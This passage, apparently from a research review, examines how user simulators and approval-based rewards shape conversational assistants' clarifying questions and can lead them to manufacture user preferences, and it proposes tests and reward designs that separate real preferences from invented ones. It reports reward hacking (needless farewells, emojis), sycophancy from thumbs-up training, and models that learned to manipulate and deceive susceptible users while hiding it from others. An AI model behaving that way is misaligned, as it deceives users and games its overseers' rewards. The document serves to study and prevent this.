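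The instructions also require the simulator to stay consistent with its earlier answers. This makes the conversation more natural, but a simulator that arbitrarily answers "light" will answer "light" again if the robot repeats the question. Real people who answer arbitrarily often give a different answer the second time, which led Converse to suspect that many of them had no opinion. If a developer tested this simulator's answers for stability, the invented ones would be as stable as the rest.

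The score in ADAPT is the share of the hidden preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. Those preferences don't include arbitrary choices, so the robot gains nothing by asking people to make them. A robot that asked about everything asked people 22 questions and satisfied 52% of their preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, which asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve the breakfast enough, satisfied nearly the same share with two questions.

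*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles indifference differently. Its simulated traveller has preferences about flights, hotels and other parts of a trip, and a language model sorts each of the assistant's messages into one of four types. If the assistant asks specifically about a preference the traveller holds, the traveller hints at it and the assistant earns 0.2. If it asks specifically about something else, the traveller gives a scripted reply that it has no specific preference there yet, or may already have mentioned it. A vague question gets a scripted request to be more specific, and any other message gets a neutral reply.

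The assistant can tell from the scripted replies whether a question has no answer or is too vague. But both kinds of question get zero reward, so training treats them alike unless they lead to different results later. When the reply is that the traveller has no preference, the assistant can't tell whether the traveller is indifferent or has already answered. After three turns in a row without a successful question, the simulated traveller volunteers a random preference. The assistant can therefore learn something by continuing to ask poor questions, which would be less likely to work with a real traveller.

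The next table compares these rules with those of three simulators from earlier sections.

| Simulator | What a user without a preference says | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Names an arbitrary option and adds that they are usually flexible | None, because only listed preferences count |
| UserBench | Has no specific preference yet, or has already mentioned it | No reward for the question, but no deduction |
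| PPP | "I don't know" | A deduction of up to 0.1 |
| CoPref | "I don't know yet" or "I'm open to anything" | Uses up one of five turns |
| Dutta and colleagues' simulator | "Please proceed with your best judgment" | Counts as an irrelevant question, with less weight early on |

An assistant would therefore learn different things from the same indifferent student in each system. For example, PPP's rule discourages the question, while ADAPT's lets the assistant ignore the answer. Each rule is reasonable for its task, but we can infer little from an assistant's success with one of these simulators about how it should treat a real student who says "either is fine".

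### Training on users who always have an answer

In many simulations, the user has an answer to every sensible question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume in their formal model that a user answers when asked a question, although their ADAPT experiments include flexible people. This assumption keeps the mathematics and programming manageable, but it also affects what the assistant learns about the value of pressing someone for an answer.

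In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 students can state a preference about tone, 20 can do so with some effort, and 30 have none. If the assistant asks them all and insists on an answer whenever someone says "I don't know", the 20 who need effort name the tone they really want, and the 30 without a preference name one at random. Of the 50 answers the assistant gets by insisting, 20 are real preferences, or 40%.

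Suppose a developer trains the assistant on simulated students who all have a hidden preference. Half state it at once, and the others state it when the assistant insists. Every answer the assistant gets by insisting is therefore real, so training doesn't teach it to doubt such answers, and it earns a higher reward if it always insists. When it meets the 100 real students, it will treat all 50 answers it gets by insisting as certain, although only 20 are real.

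The 30 will accept either tone. But suppose the assignment suggests a chatty essay, and a student says "formal" only to get on with it. An assistant that fully trusts that answer will write a formal essay, while one that treats it as weak evidence will follow the assignment.

Making simulated users more realistic generally helps. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real people's messages from WildChat. Language models graded the conversations, and these grades were the reward. Then 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and chose between pairs of them.

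People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58% of the time over the untrained one and 57% of the time over the one trained with role-play. The role-play assistant's rewards had kept rising during training, but what it learned worked only with its own simulator. Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-playing models being too predictable. Real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated, so the assistant faced situations that hadn't come up in training.

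Telling the role-playing model to adopt particular personalities, such as an impatient user, improved the resulting assistant in automated tests, but that assistant still did worse than the one trained with the simulator based on real messages. Using a role-playing model more than twice as large brought little or no further improvement. The results of the two kinds of training differed most in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator met 13 percentage points more of the requirements. They didn't differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Writing an essay in the right tone is closer to creative writing than to mathematics or coding.

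Even the more realistic simulator had a goal from the start. Suh and colleagues had a language model summarise what the person had wanted in each real conversation, then gave the simulator that summary. If a real person had worked out what they wanted halfway through, or had adopted the assistant's suggestion, the simulated version already wanted it before the first message. The study also didn't measure how the assistants dealt with no-opinion replies, so it shows that real messages make better training material, but not that they solve this problem.

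A test for manufactured preferences would need a simulated user who has no prior preference, gives an answer that depends on the wording, and then presents that answer as their own. None of these simulators includes such a user. ADAPT comes closest, but its users admit that they are flexible.

### What continuation and thumbs-up reward

An assistant can lead real users to invent preferences, and a developer might hope that training on users' reactions will discourage this. Companies have tried training on user reactions, but mainly on signs of approval or continued use rather than on "don't know" replies.

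Meta runs AI characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind them to get more people to chat and to chat more. Human annotators compared pairs of replies, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' own behaviour, including whether a user would send another message within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

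In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the main reward model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models of user behaviour were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but do give one to the final answer. The thumbs-up model therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.
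- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. A model can collect approval by flattering them.
- The share of positive reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict the reaction from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
- A user who was already happy or annoyed may react to the earlier conversation and not to the latest reply.

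The first finding applies directly to clarifying questions. The student may like the essay because the assistant first asked a good question about tone, but the thumbs-up goes to the essay. If training credits only the reply that got the thumbs-up, the assistant has an incentive to skip the question and write something long. Judging the whole conversation would give the question some of the credit, but Meta's method optimized one reply at a time.

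Continuation has a different weakness. It would count an "I don't know" typed within ten minutes as a success, and a student who leaves happily with a finished essay as a failure. Rewarding continuation can therefore encourage the same message that a penalty on "I don't know" would discourage. This follows from how Nie and colleagues define continuation, since they did not study no-opinion replies.

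Meta had also seen a learned reward go wrong. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version as better than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while earlier successful versions had mostly won between 50% and 65%. On internal test conversations, the twelfth version won only 43.7% of the time. When Meta gave it to a random group of users, they chatted 2.9% less. The company now tries to keep the win rate measured by the reward model below 65%, and it uses predictions of user behaviour only to help choose good training examples.

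Correcting the reward does not always remove a habit. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that emojis could not raise the reward. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model being trained imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An assistant that has already asked two leading questions might similarly keep asking them, even if they do not affect the reward.

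### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a second team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did use reactions directly, choosing the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined its prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Across three versions of the chatbot, they gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 (moderate) or 0.3 (aggressive).

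The prediction had looked reliable because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95. In a test with at least a million messages per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the one without this reward, and the aggressive version received 28% more.

The aggressive version also started saying goodbye for no reason. In one case, it replied with a farewell when a user said hello in the middle of a conversation. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the version without the reward. People often give a heart to the last message of a friendly conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about 280 more per million replies, while replies with "bye" rose by about 21,000 per million.

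Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version without this reward. Han and colleagues counted questions at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop may not apply to questions about tone. But in one of their examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends by asking what is wrong, while the reply predicted to earn more hearts offers general encouragement and a list of resources.

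Training on approval can therefore reduce "I don't know" replies even if the reward doesn't penalize them, because the assistant asks fewer questions. Han and colleagues did not report how often users gave such replies, so whether this happened at Meta is unknown.

Because the team measured helpfulness separately, they could see that this training lowered the score by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, which should stop the needless farewells.

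### How dissatisfied users behave

Users rarely express approval or explicit disapproval. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a widely used Chinese assistant. They searched for fixed phrases to find complaints and dismissals, and compared the wording of successive messages to find repeated and rephrased requests. They counted a reply as skimmed if the user responded within 30 seconds and too quickly to have read it properly. A language model then checked the matches.

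| Sign of dissatisfaction | Number found in 40,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Skimming the reply | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the reply | 187 |
| Clicking "dislike" | 65 |

Repeated and rephrased requests make up 93% of these signs of dissatisfaction, and dismissals just over 1%. Dissatisfied users of this assistant apparently tend to try again and seldom dismiss it. A reward that penalizes only dismissive phrases would miss most of their dissatisfaction.

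The figures don't show how common "I don't know" or "I don't care" is. Hong and colleagues were looking for reactions to unsatisfactory replies, most of which were probably answers rather than clarifying questions. A list of fixed phrases misses dismissals that are worded differently, whereas a program can more easily find requests repeated in similar words. Some people repeat a request because they want a second version, not because the first was bad.

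A rephrased request could be a useful sign of an invented preference. If a student says "formal", reads the essay and then asks for something less stiff, the first answer was probably wrong or badly informed. But a student who is happy with either tone has no reason to rephrase the request, so this signal can't reveal a preference that the assistant invented.

Asking a language model to judge users' satisfaction is not a dependable alternative. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,000 replies that users had reacted well to and 1,000 that they had reacted badly to. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the good and 11.6% of the bad. A model that Hong and colleagues trained on real reactions was more balanced, recognising 82.1% of the good and 72.4% of the bad. A developer who uses a model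 without this training as the judge will therefore tend to overestimate users' satisfaction.

### When people approve of being influenced

Training on approval has also made assistants more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model praise users excessively and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

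OpenAI had tested the update with a few users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt it was slightly off. The user test could not reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of short-term approval as the new reward. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom they had made susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became more subtle.

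These users were susceptible by design, so the experiments don't tell us how many real people would respond the same way. The experiments were also about ratings, not no-opinion replies. But an assistant that loses reward for every "I don't know" could learn a milder version of the same behaviour. It might ask open questions of students who write long, confident messages, and say "You'd prefer a formal tone, right?" to those whose short replies suggest they will agree. The number of leading questions, averaged over all students, would then look harmless.

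Later data from real users suggest the same, with some qualifications. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could distort what people believe, value or do. One sign was a user handing over a moral or personal judgement to Claude, such as whether a partner was in the wrong. Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. The paper then analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

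Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was well below average when the conversation showed that a distortion of values or actions had actually happened. Many of these users expressed regret, for example because they had sent a message Claude wrote and then felt it didn't sound like them. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave better ratings than average.

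The low ratings after a distortion offer limited reassurance. Sharma and colleagues could usually recognise a distortion of values or actions only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and users who express regret are likely to give a bad rating. This group leaves out users who never noticed the distortion or noticed it a week later. The study is also observational, so it can't show that people would have rated a more careful reply lower.

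Anthropic's training may partly counteract the effect. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a model of human preferences to select the best. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The selected replies were problematic about as often as the generated replies overall, so the selection neither discouraged problematic replies nor favoured them as raw user ratings might.

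Letting an assistant judge one's partner is much more serious than accepting a tone it suggests, and none of these ratings came from people who had first said "I don't know". We can only infer from the study that such people's ratings can't reflect an unwanted influence until they notice it. A student who accepted "formal" because the assistant proposed it may not regret the choice until days after the conversation, when the teacher returns the essay.

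## Tests and rewards that separate elicited from manufactured preferences

If a student answers "formal" once, a developer can't tell whether the student already wanted a formal essay. But elicited and manufactured preferences should behave differently when the question is reworded, time passes or something depends on the answer.

The dispute concerns the extra answers that an assistant gets because of its training. To isolate them, a developer can train two copies of the assistant, one with a penalty on "don't know" and one without, and assign users to them at random. Suppose 50 of 100 students tell the copy without the penalty which of two tones they want, and 80 of 100 tell the copy with it. A week later, someone asks all of them again in neutral words, and 45 of the 50 and 64 of the 80 repeat their answer. If the penalty made no difference to students who would have answered anyway, only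 19 (64 − 45) of the 30 extra answers were repeated. We would expect that result if 10 of the 30 students were as consistent as the first group and the other 20 chose at random both times.

The same subtraction works with other tests. The next table shows what each one would find if the extra answers were elicited or manufactured.

| Test | Elicitation predicts | Manufacture predicts |
|---|---|---|
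| Ask again later, in neutral words | Most students repeat "formal" | Many give a different answer |
| Suggest "formal" to one random half and "chatty" to the other | Both halves answer alike | Each half leans towards what the assistant suggested |
| Ask about a feature that doesn't exist | Students ask what it is or decline to choose | Many students choose anyway |
| Offer "no preference" to a random half | Few take it | Many take it |
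| Attach real consequences to a later choice | Students give something up to get the formal essay | Students take whichever essay is easier to get |
| Show students how their answer arose | They stand by it | They withdraw it |

For assistants trained on users' replies, all six tests are still proposals. Sun et al. and Kim et al., for example, tried their assistants with real people but ran none of these tests.

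### Reversing the suggestion

The second test has the best-developed theory. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn about people's preferences when the presentation influences their choices, even if each person chooses only once. People who go against a suggestion show that it didn't sway them. Because suggestions are assigned at random, these people can stand in for everyone the suggestions would not have swayed.

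Suppose an assistant asks 100 students "You'd prefer a formal tone, right?" and 80 end up with "formal". It asks another 100 "You'd prefer a chatty tone, right?" and 45 still say "formal". If F is the share choosing "formal" after the first question and C the share choosing it after the second, then

share not swayed = C + (1 - F) = 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65

share of these who prefer formal = C ÷ (C + 1 - F) = 0.45 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.69

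So about 65% of students would give the same answer to either question, and 69% of those want a formal essay. The other 35% would follow the suggestion. With groups of this size, chance could move that 35% by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

The swayed students may still have preferences. Some may want a chatty essay but be too polite or hurried to say so. Without further assumptions, the share of all students who prefer a formal essay could be anywhere between 45% and 80%. It would also be risky to assume that the swayed students resemble the others. When Goldin and Reck applied their method to a company pension plan, they found that employees whose enrolment depended on the default were more likely to want the plan.

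The test also miscounts contrarians. If 10 students in each group reject whatever the assistant suggests, the test counts them as unswayed, although their answers depend on the suggestion too. In that case, only 45% of students would give the same answer whichever suggestion they got, and 78% of those would want a formal essay. Ignoring contrarians moves the estimate closer to an even split.

The test doesn't detect students who answer at random. They say "formal" equally often after either suggestion, so they add nothing to the gap between the groups. Asking the question again later would detect them, but it can miss students who echo the assistant if the suggestion is the same both times. A developer therefore needs both tests.

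The method also assumes that the suggestion gives students no useful information. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) criticises traditional standards of consistency for making this kind of assumption. If a student has good reason to think the assistant knows what teachers like, following its suggestion is sensible, even if the student would also have followed the opposite one. The gap between the groups then measures students' trust in the assistant's advice. Whether that trust is deserved depends on why the assistant suggested "formal". If it did so because training had rewarded it for avoiding "don't know", the suggestion gave students no information about what teachers like.

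### Asking again and allowing a way out

An answer can change for good reasons. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of assistants' memory that uses four simulated users modelled on sitcom characters. Over four simulated months, five of each user's preferences about how the assistant should behave change after something happens. For instance, a user whose message went out too early may want to approve messages from then on. In 18 of 56 cases, the user also wants different behaviour at work and in private life. Li, Chen and colleagues chose the number of changes, so it isn't evidence of how often real people change their minds. But the test does show why a developer should repeat the question about the same essay and ask whether anything has happened since.

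Some inconsistency is also compatible with a real but weak preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses people who compare AI replies to produce training data. If someone chooses one reply over another in 75% of contexts, the paper accepts that training on this as a weak preference can be defensible, provided the choices vary because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently.

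A stable answer can also mislead. The student may remember saying "formal" and repeat it to seem consistent, or the assistant may have saved the answer and phrased its next question to get the same one. The second question should therefore come from a program with no access to the first conversation. Repeated questions annoy people, so a developer would want to ask only a small random sample of users.

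Questions about invented features, like survey questions about fictitious laws, avoid the problem of changing preferences. The tester could supply a made-up name, such as "the Harlow pattern", and let each copy of the assistant write its own question about it. If 40% of students ask the penalized copy for the Harlow pattern and 15% ask the other copy for it, the penalty has taught the assistant to phrase questions so that they draw answers from people who can't have a preference. But a "yes" might also mean "if you recommend it", and neither percentage measures how many answers about tone reflect no real preference. The test also deceives the students, so the tester should explain it to them afterwards.

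Offering "no preference" to a random half of students is more honest and takes almost no extra work. If many choose it, some of the answers in the other half probably reflected little or no real preference. But according to satisficing theory, some students will choose it to avoid the effort of thinking. The developer can then show the students who chose it two sample openings in random order. Students with no preference should choose each about equally often, or favour whichever came first. A clear majority for the same tone in both orders would suggest that some of them already had a preference or formed one on seeing the samples.

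### Choices with consequences and second thoughts

Economists often distrust stated preferences because people lose nothing by misstating them. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* describes two remedies. In one, participants chose an item from each of several pairs of consumer goods, and the researchers picked one of these choices at random and handed over the chosen item. Any choice could be the one that counted, so participants had reason to take each seriously. In the other, participants named the most they would pay for a snack, and the researchers drew a price at random. Participants who had bid more than that price bought the snack at that price. An honest bid was best, because bidding too much risked paying more than the snack was worth to them and bidding too little risked missing a good deal.

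An assistant could use waiting time instead of money. Suppose it has a chatty essay ready, but the student said "formal". It asks how many minutes they would wait for a formal version, then draws a waiting time at random. The student waits and gets the formal essay only if the drawn time is within their limit. A student who really wants a formal essay might offer ten minutes, while one who said "formal" to end the questions would offer none.

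Real stakes don't remove the influence of the method, since the gamblers in Las Vegas reversed their rankings while playing for money. A busy student may also offer no minutes despite having a real preference. And if one of the essays is better written, the student may choose it for the writing rather than the tone.

In the last test, students reconsider their answer after learning what may have influenced it. The assistant might say, "You said 'formal' after I suggested it. Many students choose 'chatty' when I suggest that instead. Do you still want a formal essay?" Students who had good reasons for their answer should mostly keep it. But some will defend any answer they have given, and others will take the question as a hint that they chose badly, so a control group should get the same question without the explanation. The test is weakest with the people most likely to have invented a preference,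 because students who don't mind either way will usually keep "formal" to avoid the trouble of changing it.

Asking people how sure they are does not reliably separate elicited preferences from manufactured ones. *The impact of the design of payment scales*, a study of how much people would pay for better health, reports that the range of amounts on the answer scale considerably influenced their answers. The influence was not significantly different for people who were more certain.

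### Standards for forming a preference well

These tests can show that an answer depended on the conversation, but that alone doesn't make it a bad answer. According to McKenzie and colleagues, people have to construct their preferences at least some of the time, and the issue is whether they do so reasonably. Judging that requires standards for the process as well as tests of the result.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, propose a "building code" for judging how a preference was formed. If a person had no preference before the question, a researcher has nothing to check the answer against. The researcher can still check whether the person had balanced information and faced the trade-offs, much as a building inspector checks foundations and materials.

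To give balanced information about the essay, the assistant would describe the advantages and drawbacks of both tones at similar length, varying the order between students. To draw attention to trade-offs, it would point out that a chatty essay may hold the class's attention but lose marks with a strict teacher, and ask which matters more. It should also ask about the student's aims before listing options, since a student who would have wanted a funny essay may not say so if the list omits "funny". If the student still says "either is fine" after this, that answer is as well founded as "formal" would have been.

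Payne and colleagues add that the code must fit the purpose, which can be to design something or to predict what people will do. An assistant helping to design an essay should encourage careful thought. A developer predicting which default tone students will accept when they are in a hurry should ask them when they are in a hurry, because careful thought could change their answer.

There is little evidence on how well the code works in practice. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure meant to counter the prominence effect, in which people give the most important consideration more weight when they choose between options than when they match the options in value. The reversal in the road safety study is an example. The weights the procedure produced appeared free of the effect, but only two people, both managers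 of oyster habitats, took part.

### Crediting information instead of answers

Tests can reveal a bad habit after training, but a better reward might prevent it. One approach is to reward a question for how much the reply helps, rather than for whether the user gave an answer. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) do this with a method called CIGAsk, training small models to answer factual questions that can be ambiguous. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

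A second model, which training never changes, estimates how probable the correct answer is given the conversation so far. It does this once with the user's reply and once with the reply removed. The credit for the question is

credit = 0.3 × (log probability of the correct answer with the reply - log probability without it)

The program limits the difference in brackets to between -0.5 and 2. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 25% to 75%, the difference is about 1.1 and the credit is 0.33. If the user only repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the credit is close to zero.

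This credit can't teach the model when to ask, because it applies only after the model has asked a question. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It also rewards the final answer based on how closely it matches the correct one.

The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model performed on questions about financial reports. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer, and a score of 1 is perfect.

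| Version | Answer score | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when the request was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the credit for information | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for asking at the right time | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Before this training, the model scored 0.581 and never asked a question. Li, Wu and Meng trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When the model in training also estimated the probabilities, the answer score fell to 0.607, probably because the standard for a good question changed as the model did.

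Sometimes the model wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it without waiting for the user, a failure especially relevant to manufactured preferences. Failures of this and other kinds were about twice as common without the reward for asking at the right time.

Deng and colleagues use a similar credit for their shopping assistant, where not asking earns zero. When they instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, the agent completed 13.2% of its tasks, fewer than the 15.4% it completed without help from questions. It completed 17.8% when the reward measured information.

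### Asking only when the answer is worth the effort

Information is not always useful. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate is willing to relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Both answers can contain the same amount of information, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter.

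Value-of-information methods therefore test whether a reply could improve what the assistant does next. The idea is older than language models. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016) cites work from 2000 onwards and notes that a few informative questions often allow nearly optimal decisions, even when much about the person's preferences is still unknown. So an assistant may not need to turn every "don't know" into an answer.

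The method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested on the breakfast robot works this way. A language model lists several things the user might want and estimates how likely each is. It then imagines the user's reply to a possible question in each case, and what the assistant would do after hearing it. The assistant asks only if

expected worth of the result after a reply - cost of the question and reply > expected worth of acting now

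When the user can correct a result, the right-hand side also includes the expected benefit of a correction minus the effort of making it. For an essay, the assistant could write a draft and let the student object.

In a test with ambiguous factual questions, the value-of-information method gave answers of similar quality to two alternatives that asked questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4 mini, the alternatives asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, only the value-of-information method made fewer clarification requests in total, counting corrections, when users could correct the answer. In the breakfast test, it satisfied 56% to 59% of people's preferences when it had examples of other people's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

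The method requires no training, though a developer could use the same calculation as a reward. It looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question whose main benefit is to make the next one easier. It also works only when there is a specific decision to improve, so it can score a question about the tone of this essay but not one meant to build a general profile of the student.

### How the two approaches treat no-opinion replies

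Neither approach has a separate penalty for "don't know", but they differ in what they make of the reply.

| Reply to a question about tone | CIGAsk | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | About zero credit for information, while the reward for asking about an ambiguous request remains | The assistant bears the cost of asking and acts on its best guess |
| "I don't care" | About zero credit, although the reply is complete | The reply shows that either tone will do, so further questions about tone are worthless |
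| "Yes" to a suggested "formal" | Credit if the recorded answer is "formal", a deduction if it is "chatty" | Depends on how often the assistant expects students to echo it |

CIGAsk therefore penalizes "don't know" much less than PPP does. If a request is ambiguous, asking and getting no information still earns 0.6 more than not asking, before the program scores the final answer. Training compares the credits of different questions about the same request, so questions that get "don't know" still become rarer than those that get useful replies. But unlike in PPP, a useless answer earns no more than no answer.

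But CIGAsk can do this only because it has the correct answer and a label showing whether the request is ambiguous. Its simulated users always know what they meant. For a student who is happy with either tone, there is no single correct answer to record. If a developer records what the student eventually says, an echoed "formal" becomes the correct answer and earns full credit, so the reward can no longer detect a manufactured preference. Deng and colleagues' reward has the same limitation because it requires the user's true goal.

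Value-of-information methods can choose a question without knowing the true preference, but they need a realistic model of how people reply. Suppose 60% of students want a formal essay and 40% a chatty one, and an essay scores 1 if it has the right tone and 0 if it doesn't. Writing a formal essay without asking scores 0.6 on average. A neutral question that everyone answers truthfully raises this to 1, a gain of 0.4. If the assistant suggests "formal" and half of those who want a chatty essay agree, the average rises only to 0.8, a gain of 0.2. An assistant that accounts for this will choose the neutral question, while one that assumes all replies are truthful will value both questions equally and treat every "yes" as a true preference.

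Park and colleagues assume that users know their own preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method only with simulated users, whose replies come from a stored intention or list of preferences, and they call testing with real users an important next step.

The reversed-suggestion test could supply some of the missing knowledge. In the example with two groups of 100 students, 80 said "formal" when the assistant suggested it, but 45 said so when it suggested "chatty". If no students chose the opposite of whatever was suggested, 45 of the 80 who accepted "formal", or 56%, would have asked for it regardless of the suggestion. An assistant with this figure could treat a "yes" as weak evidence, and a developer could use it to decide how much credit to give the answer.
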